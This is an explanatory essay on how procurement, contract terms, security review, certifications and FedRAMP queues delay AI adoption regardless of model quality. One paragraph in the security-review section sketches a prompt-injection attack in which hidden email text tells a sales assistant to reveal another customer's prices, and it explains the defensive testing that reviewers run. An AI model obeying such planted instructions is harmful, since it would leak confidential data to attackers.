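# Procurement, security review and data access as delays in AI adoption that do not depend on model quality

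## What it means for an adoption delay not to depend on the model

Adoption delay is the time between an AI system's release and its routine use in an organisation that would benefit from it. Some of the delay occurs because the system still makes too many mistakes for the job, and some because people need time to learn what to do with it. Getting permission to use the system also takes time. Before staff at a company, hospital or ministry can use an AI product on real work, the organisation usually has to approve the vendor, sign a contract, review the product for security and compliance, and grant it access to internal data. Payroll software and cloud storage go through much the same steps.

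The capability-independent delay is the part of the adoption delay that would stay the same if the model were better and nothing else changed. Buyers, lawyers, security staff and regulators set how long procurement, security review and data access take, and a better model would not obviously shorten a contract negotiation. The size of this delay affects how fast the world outside AI labs would change after a sudden jump in what AI can do, which forecasters disagree about.

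### From release to routine use

Suppose an AI developer releases an assistant that looks up customer records and drafts replies, and the sales department of a large company wants it. The developer chooses the release date, but people inside the buying company make almost every later decision. Few companies publish how they make such decisions, but the software company GitLab does, and its handbook gives a fair idea of the steps involved.

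Under GitLab's *Architecture Review Board (ARB)*, a set of rules last changed in March 2026, a sales manager who has compared products and picked one still needs the board's approval to buy it. The rules cover new software and explicitly list AI tools. The department files a form with the problem, the alternatives it considered, the systems and data affected, the cost and the contract terms. The board's chair, the head of enterprise architecture, reads every form and can directly approve a low-risk request that fits existing standards or return an incomplete one. Expensive or cross-departmental requests go to the next board session, and a request for an assistant that reads customer records probably would too. The chief information officer, the chair and the heads of corporate IT, data, business systems, corporate security and procurement then approve the request, approve it with conditions,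 defer it or reject it. A department that disagrees can appeal through its own executive to the chief information officer and the chief executive.

The purchase can begin once the board approves it. If the spending exceeds $100,000, the procurement department must also run a tender. GitLab's *Tips for Submitting a Zip Request* describes a purchase form that adds groups of approvers depending on what the department is buying. GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management* makes the supplier's security review part of the same purchasing process and involves the privacy, legal, IT and personnel teams. According to GitLab's *Information Security and Artificial Intelligence Management System*, lawyers handle the contract and the privacy review, while corporate security manages identities and role-based access. The data connection depends on that access.

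A department needs the board's approval even for a pilot if the trial uses production data or a link to other systems. Without that approval, it can test the assistant only on invented records. After a successful pilot, the head of sales decides whether to roll the product out, and the salespeople decide, in practice, whether to use it. The board's rules set no number of days for any of these steps, only that the board meets "on a regular cadence".

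*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026), by Fabricio Costa of the IT services firm HCLTech, describes a similar sequence: model selection, integration, governance, redesign of work, adoption and realised business value. Each stage has its own owner and its own way of failing, and model selection is usually the fastest. Costa drew the sequence from experience with clients, and the shares of effort and survival given for the stages are illustrative, so the list is useful for identifying the stages but not for estimating how long they take.

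### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

The best-known general case for slow AI adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It separates four processes that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, sometimes with changes to norms, laws and the structure of firms.

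The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that each stage from invention to adoption has its own speed limit, and that a breakthrough in methods raises only the limit on invention. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title list some of the other limits: the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, users' learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms. The argument is meant to hold however fast the methods improve.

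Electrification is the main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines, which also changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. For areas where mistakes can do serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, and they found none that used modern language-model technology. They name safety as a major reason.

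A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Many of these barriers lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design cannot remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the barriers should lie outside it, which makes their thesis partly a recommendation. They also distinguish changes in users' habits, which are slow but fairly predictable, from changes to organisations and laws, which often need many parties to act together and whose timing is much harder to foresee. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the drawbacks. Approval steps are mostly organisational and legal.

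The thesis is conditional. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) holds that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does, which leaves capability some role. It also criticises people for treating a bottleneck as the end of the conversation. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, the next question is how to make trials faster. A delay that does not depend on the model can therefore still be open to reform.

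For approval steps, the thesis gives a reason to expect delay but very little measurement of it. The original essay is explicitly a statement of a worldview, and it does not measure how long contracts or security reviews take. The example of electrification mostly shows delay from redesigning work, and factory owners could buy a dynamo without a security review.

### A test, and three things "better AI" can mean

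A delay depends on the model to the extent that a better model would shorten it while the organisation's staff, rules and calendar stayed the same. If a security review takes 60 days with today's model and would take 50 with one that made fewer errors, then 10 of those days depend on the model's capability and the other 50 do not. The distinction applies to days rather than whole steps, since a single step can include both kinds.

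Some delays clearly do not depend on the model. GitLab's board checks whether the company already pays for a similar tool, and the check takes the same time however good the assistant is. Settling access rights is another example. Costa observes that an assistant that ignores them is unfit for use, however intelligent it is. Making the assistant more intelligent does not settle who may see which records.

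A better model can change three things in an approval, and a delay may depend on one of them but not another.

The quality of the product under review is one factor that could affect the delay. A more accurate assistant might give reviewers less to object to, or it might not change their questions at all.

Model quality can also mean the quality of the AI that the reviewers use. The product under review stays the same, but the security team gets a tool that reads the supplier's documents and drafts the findings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a stronger version of this idea from supporters of rapid diffusion, who argue that highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment bottlenecks, which would make past technologies a poor guide. Opponents expect regulatory approval, liability and organisational change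 to delay adoption "regardless of capability level". The paper calls the current evidence mixed.

The last is the product's value to the buyer. An executive who stands to save a great deal of money can get a request reviewed first, even if the forms and the reviewers' tools stay the same. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that AI might be compelling enough for organisations to adopt it quickly despite the barriers, or for nimble firms that ignore the rules to outcompete those that follow them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have disagreed over how much such pressure matters.

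A new model release can change the product under review, the tools the reviewer uses, and how hard the sales department pushes for approval, all at the same time. If approvals sped up after a release, the dates alone would not be enough to tell which of these changes was responsible.

### Where the time in an approval goes

The calendar length of an approval step is also a mixture. Leaving overlaps aside, it is the sum of four kinds of time.

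Working time is the time people spend working on the approval. At GitLab, the department spends it describing the alternatives and the effects on other systems on the intake form.

Queueing time is the time a request spends waiting for reviewers who are busy with other requests. After the chair reads a form and sends it to the full board, the form stays on the agenda until the next session, and nobody needs to work on it before then.

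A fixed waiting period is time that must pass under a law, standard or contract, whatever anyone does. For example, after a public body in the European Union announces the winner of a large tender, it generally has to wait at least ten days before signing the contract, even if every document is perfect. EU procurement law requires this wait so that losing bidders can object.

Decision time is the time an accountable person takes to decide whether to accept a risk once the evidence is ready. When a GitLab department appeals a rejection, the board supplies its reasons and an analysis of the impact. The executives then decide, which may take an afternoon or a month.

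An approval that takes eight weeks might involve only three days of work. Nobody can tell from the total time alone whether filling in forms faster would make much difference.

### Telling approval apart from other delays

Published figures for adoption delay rarely separate its causes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, so approval accounts for only part of the delay. Interviews have the same problem. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025), eight participants described institutional inertia and attributed it to a combination of caution, uneven technical skill and governance processes that move far more slowly than AI development.

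Redesigning work and training staff are fairly easy to separate in principle from getting permission to use a product, because an organisation can have every permission it needs and still get nothing from the product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) argues that firms must do more than obtain access; they have to discover valuable uses, encourage workers to try them and fit the technology into existing routines. Most of this work starts after approval, although a pilot makes the boundary less clear.

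Delays caused by missing capability are harder to identify because they can look like review delays. For example, a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software, did well in the company's own validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If a hospital held out for a better tool, the delay was due to the quality of the product, even if committees were reviewing it at the same time.

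Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is a borderline case because the objections to it concerned both data collection and the accuracy of its output. In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, published a data protection impact assessment it had commissioned, which identified four high risks. SURF complained that it could not tell what personal data Microsoft collected about users, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). It also complained that Copilot could give false information about people. The false information included academic papers that did not exist, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*.

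Nine months later the review had progressed but was not finished. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by the consultancy that did the assessment, rated two risks as medium and nine as low. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's practice of keeping pseudonymised usage data for 18 months. Institutions could consider limited use if they took many precautions, and SURF planned to reassess it in six months. In May 2026, Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, written for Microsoft, reported that the latest reassessment had left the recommendation unchanged.

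A model that never invented a paper would remove much of the accuracy problem, but perhaps not all of it, because the reviewers also wanted changes to the user interface and more control over Copilot's filters. To that extent, missing capability caused the delay, even though it happened in a privacy review. Microsoft sets the retention period by policy, so a better model would not shorten it.

However, the two problems overlapped, and Microsoft had to solve both to get a clean result. A better model alone might not have brought full clearance any sooner, because the retention risk would have stayed at medium. Reviewers would also have had to retest even a flawless model. Shortening the retention period alone would still have left the accuracy problem. When obstacles overlap like this, adding up the days attributed to each doesn't give the total delay.

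### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the case for slow diffusion through approval steps comes down to four premises:

1. Useful deployment must pass the approval steps.
2. The length of those steps does not depend on how good the product is.
3. The steps are a large part of the total adoption delay.
4. Better AI cannot carry out the steps faster.

If all four hold, a sudden improvement in AI would still spread at the pace of institutions.

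The word "useful" matters in the first premise because employees can use a chatbot that their employer never approved, and a supplier can put a new model inside a product that the customer approved long ago. The premise holds only if such routes deliver a small part of the benefit. The second premise has to cover the product's value as well as its quality, because a buyer who is eager for a valuable product may move faster. The fourth premise concerns the reviewers' own tools, and is needed because the model behind the new product could also speed up its review.

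The third premise is that the delay is large enough to matter. Suppose an organisation takes 24 months from a model's release to its routine use, and nine of those months go to approval and cannot be shortened. A model so good that it needed no further development, redesign or training would still take nine months to reach routine use. If approval took only one month, hardly anyone would notice the delay, even if the other premises were all true.

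## Vendor approval and contracts

Before signing a contract for an AI product, a company usually makes a business case and finds the money, compares suppliers, checks the chosen supplier for risk, and negotiates terms. The security review and decisions about data access often happen at the same time, but buying takes time even when neither raises a problem.

### The buying sequence

The business case is a written argument that the product will earn or save more than it costs. The sales department in the earlier example would have to estimate how many hours its assistant would save. That is hard to do before anyone has used it, so the department may ask for a pilot first. If the department has already spent this year's budget, the request may also have to wait for the next budget round, which could be most of a year away.

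A buyer can compare suppliers by collecting three quotes or by running a formal tender, in which it issues its requirements, collects written offers and scores them. It also needs people who can tell a good AI product from a bad one. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, based on interviews with 15 practitioners at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations, found that non-specialists usually evaluated the tools because in-house expertise was lacking.

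The supplier risk check is about the company more than the product. Procurement staff want to know whether the supplier is solvent, who owns it, what insurance it carries and which other companies it relies on, and they usually ask for security certificates. AI makes this check longer because a start-up may sell an assistant that runs on a second company's model in a third company's data centre, and the buyer then has to assess all three.

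The supplier typically sends its standard contract, the buyer's lawyers mark it up, and the supplier's lawyers reply. Each round may need only a few hours of reading but take a week or more, because the lawyers on both sides have other contracts to review. Some large buyers insist on using their own standard contract, which mostly moves the work to the supplier. Finally, someone authorized to commit the contract amount has to sign.

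### The terms that hold up AI contracts

Much of an AI contract is ordinary software contract. Five terms tend to cause more argument than the rest.

One contract issue is whether the supplier may train its models on the customer's data. Suppliers want usage data to improve their products. Customers worry that confidential material could turn up in answers to other people, and they may have no legal right to share personal data for training. The large AI developers now generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so lawyers argue more about the exceptions, such as user feedback, logs kept to detect abuse, and usage statistics. Dutch universities, for example, objected to how long Microsoft kept usage data from Copilot.

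Data location is difficult because data can be stored in one place and processed in another. A supplier may agree to store a European customer's files in Europe but still want to send requests to whichever data centre has spare chips. In the interview study, one technology director preferred Copilot because the organisation's data stayed inside SharePoint, the Microsoft document system it already used. Two participants described trouble sharing data across borders under different privacy laws.

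The supplier's standard contract often limits its liability for errors to about a year's fees, while a wrong answer to an important customer could cost the buyer far more. The supplier argues that the buyer chose how to use the product and should have checked the output. The buyer replies that it cannot inspect the model. A more accurate product should make this clause easier to agree on, since the supplier would expect to pay out less often, although the worst case might be just as expensive.

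Suppliers usually agree that the customer owns the outputs, but US copyright law protects only work with a human author, so a text that a model wrote alone may have no owner. The customer also wants the supplier to pay if a third party claims that an output copies its work. Suppliers often agree to this subject to conditions, such as the customer leaving the content filters on, which the lawyers then negotiate.

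The last of the five terms is notice of model changes. Running old models ties up computing capacity, so suppliers want to retire them on their own schedule. A buyer that has tested one version wants months of notice and the right to keep using it, because the test results may be a poor guide to how the replacement performs. This term also affects how quickly a new model can reach customers inside a product they have already approved.

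A better model would do little to settle these disputes, except those over liability, because they are mostly about who controls data, rights and timing. Experience probably helps more, since a supplier that has agreed contract wording with a few demanding customers can offer it to the next one.

### What banking rules add

Banks have less freedom to accept a supplier's standard terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, regulates their contracts with outside suppliers of digital services. Before signing, a bank must investigate the supplier, consider whether the bank would depend too heavily on one company, and decide whether the service supports a "critical or important" function. This is roughly a function whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances or operations. The contract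 must state where the supplier will store and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing the location. The bank must also keep a register of all such contracts.

The requirements are stricter for critical functions. The contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank must also have a workable plan for leaving the supplier and tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time.

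These rules could speed up a purchase from a supplier that already serves banks, because both sides know which clauses the contract needs. But a start-up that rents its model from another company may be unable to promise an auditor access to that company's systems. The extra delay comes from investigating the supplier, negotiating the contract and deciding whether a function is critical. DORA doesn't set a number of days for the bank's assessment. In the United States, the federal banking regulators' 2023 joint guidance describes a similar sequence of planning, investigation, negotiation and monitoring, but it has no comparable list of compulsory clauses.

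### Waiting periods in public procurement

Public bodies have to follow procurement laws that include waiting periods. For larger contracts, the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets a minimum time for suppliers to submit offers. The UK Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* (2023), which replaced Britain's version of the EU rules in February 2025, sets its own time limits. Both systems also have a standstill, a pause between announcing the winner and signing the contract.

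| Minimum period | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in an open tender, submitted electronically | 30 days | 25 days, if the buyer supplies all documents at the start |
| The same, after an early notice of the planned purchase | 15 days | 10 days |
| The same, in an urgent case | 15 days | 10 days |
| Requests to take part in a two-stage tender | 30 days | 25 days |
| Standstill before signing | 10 days | 8 working days |

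A British ministry that runs an ordinary open tender therefore has to wait about five weeks, on top of the time it needs to write its requirements and judge the offers. A two-stage tender, which the European Union calls a restricted procedure, could add another 25 days to the ministry's wait, because suppliers first ask to take part and only the chosen ones then submit full offers.

According to the UK Government's *Guidance on Time Periods* (2024), the periods are meant to give suppliers reasonable time to prepare and to keep Britain in line with its international obligations. Even if a supplier with a good AI system wrote its offer in an afternoon, the ministry couldn't close the tender early. If a losing supplier sues and notifies the authority before the standstill ends, the law automatically stops the authority from signing, according to Capital Law's *Challenging Procurement Decisions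 under the Procurement Act 2023*. This can make the delay much longer than the standstill's eight working days.

Early notice saves less time than it appears to in the table. To qualify for the ten-day period, a British authority must publish the notice at least 40 days before the tender begins. The authority can write its requirements during those 40 days, so early notice helps an authority that knows well in advance what it wants to buy.

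The rest of the procedure also suits purchases that buyers can describe in advance. Under the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, an authority may consult suppliers first, but its tender documents must contain clear requirements, the criteria for choosing a winner and their relative importance. It must check whether the law excludes any bidder, ask about subcontractors and check whether they are on the government's debarment list. In a multi-stage procedure, it may refine the criteria until it invites final offers. An authority that learned halfway through about a much more capable kind of product might have to cancel the tender and start again.

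In September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* announced a plan to cut the number of EU procedures from five to three and let companies submit their documents only once. The Commission expects the reform to save €650 million a year in administrative costs, including €570 million for companies. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that more of the checks for excluded bidders would be automated. These parts of the plan would reduce paperwork but not compulsory waiting periods. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, according to Europalov, a website that follows EU legislation.

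### How long purchases take

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, measured how long the US Department of Defense took to get from solicitation, when an agency asks for offers, to the award of a contract. It covered about 235,000 contracts and orders worth more than $250,000 each. The median time fell from 41 days in fiscal year 2019 to 32 days in 2022, and for information technology it was 25 days over the whole period. But for awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 to 255 days.

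A median of 25 days is shorter than many accounts of government buying would suggest, but the count starts only after market research and the writing of requirements. GAO lists twelve milestones in a defence purchase, and four, including the approval of the buying plan and the funded purchase request, come before the solicitation. The main federal database records the dates of only two of the twelve, the solicitation and the award. A separate tracker is supposed to record all twelve for contracts above $250 million, but GAO found gaps in its data. Even with these records, it is hard to tell how much of the time in a typical purchase is spent judging offers and how much is spent negotiating.

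Competition seems to add little time to an ordinary defence purchase. In 2022 the median time was 31 days for competitive purchases and 35 days for non-competitive ones. The comparison is rough because the department may buy different things with and without competition. Among new stand-alone contracts of $50 million or more, competitive ones took longer, with a median of 262 days compared with 207 days for non-competitive ones.

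Government buying appears to have been even slower in the past. In 1995, GAO reported that federal IT contracts under $250,000 took an average of 158 days to award and those of $25 million or more took 669 days. The two reports cover different purchases, and a few very slow cases can raise an average, so the improvement since then is probably smaller than it looks.

In Europe, the average award procedure rose from 62.5 days in 2011 to 96.4 days in 2021, according to *Public procurement* (Berger, 2024), a talk by a member of the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body. The Court noted that procedures had become longer and criticised the 2014 reform for failing to make public tenders more attractive to businesses. The compulsory waiting periods don't explain the increase, because the 2014 directive cut the standard minimum time for offers in an open tender to 35 days, from 52 under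 the 2004 directive.

Private companies do not have to publish such dates, and the people who collect them often have a commercial interest in the results. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveys health-care organisations about how fast they buy AI, but it also invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, and benefits if others believe that customers are buying quickly. Makers of sales software publish average "sales cycles" and sell tools that promise to shorten them. A sales cycle may also begin with the salesperson's first call, long before the customer has decided to buy. Such figures may be roughly right, but they are weak evidence of how long approval takes.

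All of these counts end at or near contract signing, so they don't measure whether people use the product. A hospital, for example, can buy a system that its doctors then ignore. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) treat an organisation's decision to buy an AI tool as separate from a professional's decision to consult it.

### Pilots that stall

The interview study's researchers spoke to the 15 practitioners at buying organisations between March and May 2025. They reported that promising pilots often stalled in review or procurement, which slowed projects and delayed deployment. They cite two participants for this finding, the head of digital transformation at a conservation organisation in Switzerland and the AI lead of one in India.

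Two people's accounts can show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and the study gives no durations. Eleven of the 15 participants worked for environmental organisations, and the researchers recruited through a network of organisations they already worked with. Besides procurement problems, the same organisations had data scattered across incompatible systems and few people who could maintain an AI product, so some of the stalled pilots might have failed to spread even with a contract in place.

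### Legitimate shortcuts

Many organisations skip most of the buying process by using a contract they already have. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so a company that has a contract with one of them can often switch on a new model and pay for it on the same bill. This removes most of the supplier risk check and much of the negotiation. If the company has already committed to a level of cloud spending, it may not need a new budget either. The model developer's own terms can still apply, and the company must review how staff will use the model and which data it will process.

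The public-sector equivalent is a framework agreement, in which a public body selects suppliers and sets the main terms in advance, and other bodies place orders under it. A dynamic market is similar, but new suppliers can join at any time. In Britain, the standstill is optional for purchases made either way, according to the part of the Procurement Act titled *Award of public contracts and procedures*, and the minimum period for offers in a dynamic market is only ten days.

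The US defence figures suggest that ordering under an existing contract saves a lot of time. The median was 21 days for such an order and 97 days for a new stand-alone contract. Large purchases are slower and more often need a new contract, but the gap remains among purchases under $10 million, at 18 days against 90. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys routine supplies, makes the saving look larger than it is elsewhere, because it often uses computers to place orders and almost 90% of its orders have the same solicitation and award date. For purchases under $10 million, the medians were 47 days against 64 in the Army, 48 against 117 in the Navy and 35 against 88 in the Air Force.

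Setting up the underlying contract still took a median of 179 days. The shortcut spreads this delay over many later orders, which favours suppliers already on the list. A start-up with a better product may have to wait for the list to open or find a listed company to sell through. Similarly, three participants in the interview study said they stayed with their existing vendors because their donors' procurement rules and a lack of expertise kept them from exploring other options.

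For a small team, the quickest legitimate route is a self-service plan, which a manager can buy online with a company card. This avoids a tender and negotiation, and often a formal business case, but the company's rules have to allow it. The team also has to accept the supplier's terms unchanged, including those on training data and liability, even if it disagrees with them.

### The four kinds of time in a purchase

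Only the fixed waiting periods are easy to quantify. They total about five weeks in an ordinary British open tender and about 40 days in an EU open tender with electronic offers. A British order under a framework can avoid the compulsory standstill, and a private company usually has no statutory wait.

Working time goes into the business case, the requirements, the suppliers' offers, the scoring and the contract drafts. Queueing time builds up when these documents wait for a specialist, and GAO lists the availability of contracting staff among the factors that affect how long an award takes. Queueing time also includes waiting for a budget round or a board meeting. Decision time comes mostly near the end, when an executive has to decide whether to accept a cap on the supplier's liability, or a bank has to decide whether it can rely on a young company for a critical function.

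The published figures don't separate these last three kinds, but together they can outweigh the compulsory waits. The average EU procedure grew by 34 days over a decade, while the standard minimum period for offers fell by 17. For the largest US defence purchases, the median time grew by 70 days in three years. A private company that takes six months to buy an AI product spends nearly all of that time on work, queues and decisions, which it could in principle reorganise without a change in the law.

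## Security review and compliance certification

In a security review, the buyer tries to find out how likely it is that something will go wrong. The review usually runs alongside the contract negotiation, which settles what the supplier owes the buyer if something does. The buyer's security team studies the product, the supplier's defences and the links to the buyer's systems. It can then clear the product, clear it with conditions or turn it down.

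### What a reviewer checks

Most reviews begin with a questionnaire. The supplier answers a few dozen to several hundred questions about encryption, backups, staff background checks, subcontractors and how fast it repairs known flaws. Many suppliers keep a library of prepared answers, so an ordinary questionnaire may take them only a day or two. Unusual questions take longer because a security engineer has to answer them between other jobs. The reviewer then asks for proof of the most important answers, such as a copy of a policy or a record of a setting.

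The reviewer also needs a diagram of the product's architecture and data flows. With the sales assistant, a salesperson's question might go from a browser to a start-up's server, which fetches the customer's record, adds it to the question and sends both to another company's model. Each company may keep a copy in its logs. The reviewer wants to know what data reaches each system, who can read it and how long it stays there. AI products often send data to more places than older software does, and a single request can contain a customer's whole history.

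In a penetration test, a hired specialist tries to break into the product. The test usually takes a week or two, but good testers may be booked up for weeks. The supplier then fixes the serious flaws and asks for a retest. Most buyers read a summary of the supplier's latest test, although a large bank might insist on running its own.

Logging matters more for an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, than for most products. If an agent changes a customer's address, the company needs to be able to find out later who asked for the change, what the agent had read and which tools it used. This is hard when the agent works through an employee's account, because the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name.

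AI also brings risks that older questionnaires leave out. The best known is prompt injection, in which somebody hides hostile instructions in text the model will read. For example, a stranger could email the sales department with a line of white text telling the assistant to reply with another customer's prices. The model receives the email together with the company's own instructions, and may follow the email's instead. Reviewers test the assistant with hostile emails and documents, and work out the worst a successful attack could do. They may also check whether one user can extract another's data, and whether other software runs the model's output as code without checking it.

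A better model could shorten this part of the review. If it resists injection well, the testers find less and the supplier has less to repair. But the reviewers still have to run the tests, and even a low failure rate may be too high. If each injection attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who sends 3,000 emails has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Security teams therefore tend to limit the damage as well, for example by letting the assistant draft replies but not send them. Building such a limit takes about the same work however good the model is.

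Most of the other checks concern the supplier's staff, servers and practices, which a new model does not change. The review may take only a few days of a reviewer's work. The rest of the time is spent waiting for the supplier's replies, for a retest, or for the reviewer to finish another case. At the end, a manager has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks.

### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

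A supplier with hundreds of customers would have to answer much the same questions hundreds of times. It can avoid some of this work by paying an outside auditor to check its security once and then showing every customer the result.

| | What the auditor examines | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the supplier's security controls | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls and whether they worked in practice | A past period, usually three to twelve months |
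| ISO 27001 | The supplier's system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits |
| ISO 42001 | The supplier's system for managing its development or use of AI | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits |

SOC 2 is a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm audits the supplier's controls, which are routine safeguards such as requiring a second engineer to approve each software change. Every audit covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The result is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate. The supplier also decides which of its systems the audit covers, so a careful reviewer checks whether the new AI product is among them.

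ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. The company has to identify its risks, choose controls for them, check whether the controls work and fix what doesn't. An auditor first reads the documents and then looks at how the company works in practice. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. For example, a company has to assess how its AI systems could affect people and assign responsibility for the systems from design to retirement.

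None of these audits establishes that a particular model is accurate or resists prompt injection. A supplier may have all of them or none, regardless of how good its model is. The audits mainly shorten the security questionnaire, and the buyer still has to examine the data flows and AI risks in its own setting.

### Why a Type II report takes months

Suppose a start-up has a rule to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that the company has a sensible way to carry it out. For a Type II report, the auditor also takes a list of everyone who left during the period and checks when their accounts were closed, usually for a sample of them. If the period runs from January to June, the auditor can't have all the evidence before the end of June.

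The period is therefore a fixed wait. A faster auditor or better software could shorten only the weeks of checking and writing that follow. The start-up can choose a shorter period, and three months is common for a first report, but some customers will want six months or a year.

However, the wait for a Type II report often doesn't delay the buyer. The supplier goes through it once, not for each customer, and can begin while its engineers are still building the product. Established suppliers renew their reports every year and nearly always have a recent one. Adding a new model to a service the audit already covers usually doesn't restart the period. The wait most delays young companies whose first large customer asks for a report they haven't begun. Even then, the customer may accept a Type I report for the time being, on condition that the Type II report follows.

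### FedRAMP's traditional route

Few companies publish how long their security reviews take. The US government publishes some figures through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for use by federal agencies. Most AI assistants are cloud services, meaning that they run on the supplier's computers and customers use them over the internet. The programme dates from 2011 and is meant to let many agencies reuse a single assessment. An official at each agency must still grant an authority to operate, the formal decision that a system may run on a government network.

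On the traditional route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, a supplier first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. The supplier then wrote a security plan and hired an outside assessor to test the service. The plan alone has 17 appendices, according to *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software. The sponsoring agency reviewed the results and authorised the service, and FedRAMP carried out a final review before other agencies could rely on the work.

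In a review of its year, FedRAMP (2025) described the programme as "in crisis" in late 2024. The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A supplier new to the programme could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find an agency to sponsor it. An industry group quoted in the document complained that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

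Changes to an approved service were slow too. A software trade association said in 2023 that approval of a significant change took four to twelve months, so an AI supplier making a large change to its service could face another long wait. FedRAMP also concluded that its requirements had pushed suppliers to build separate government versions of their products, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

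### The backlog in numbers

By July 2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to a post it published in July 2025. It had averaged fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years, and more than 75 services were waiting for review.

These figures are enough to estimate the wait. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, relates the length of a queue to the time spent in it. In a steady queue, the average wait W equals the number waiting, L, divided by the number completed per unit of time, λ:

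W = L / λ

With 75 services waiting and 50 completed a year, the wait is 75 / 50 = 1.5 years, or 18 months. The true figure was probably a little higher, because more than 75 services were waiting and fewer than 50 were completed a year. The same calculation gives the other waits in this table.

| | Waiting | Completed per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 75 | 50 | 18 months |
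| Start of fiscal year 2025, at the planned pace | 90 | 50 | 22 months |
| The July 2024 backlog at the pace of fiscal 2025 | 75 | 144 | 6 months |
| July 2025 | 15 | 144 | 5 weeks |

The results fit the review times FedRAMP reported, which were one to two years before the change and typically under five weeks in July 2025, when fewer than 15 services were waiting. The fit is rough because the law describes long-run averages, while this queue grew and then shrank.

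Output roughly tripled, which on its own would have cut the wait from 18 months to six. The wait fell to five weeks because the queue also disappeared. In fiscal 2023 suppliers submitted 67 packages of documents for review, then a record, while FedRAMP was completing fewer than 50 a year, so the queue was likely to grow. Once completions overtook submissions, the queue shrank every month. A modest shortage of reviewers can therefore cause very long waits, and ending the shortage can remove most of the delay.

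Little's law doesn't show how long anyone worked on a package. If a supplier waited 18 months, a reviewer may have spent a few days or several weeks on its package.

### How FedRAMP cleared the backlog

By December 2024 FedRAMP had made the backlog its top priority, moving nearly all its staff onto the final reviews and putting most other work aside. The board that oversees the programme also changed the standard of review. Reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, but now they only had to make sure agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves.

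In late April 2025, FedRAMP reported that 25 packages remained in its queue, the fewest since July 2022. By the end of the fiscal year in September, it had cleared the backlog and completed a record 144 authorisations, according to its timeline.

Automated assessment through the new 20x route explains very little of the fall in authorisation times. The government announced 20x in March 2025, but the pilot accepted its first packages on 30 May, after the queue had already fallen to 25. Of the year's 144 authorisations, 131 went through the traditional route and only 13 through 20x. Some accounts still credit 20x. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, dated the fall from over a year to about five weeks from the launch of 20x, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access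 to Secure Services* (2026) attributes the fall to automation and streamlined reviews.

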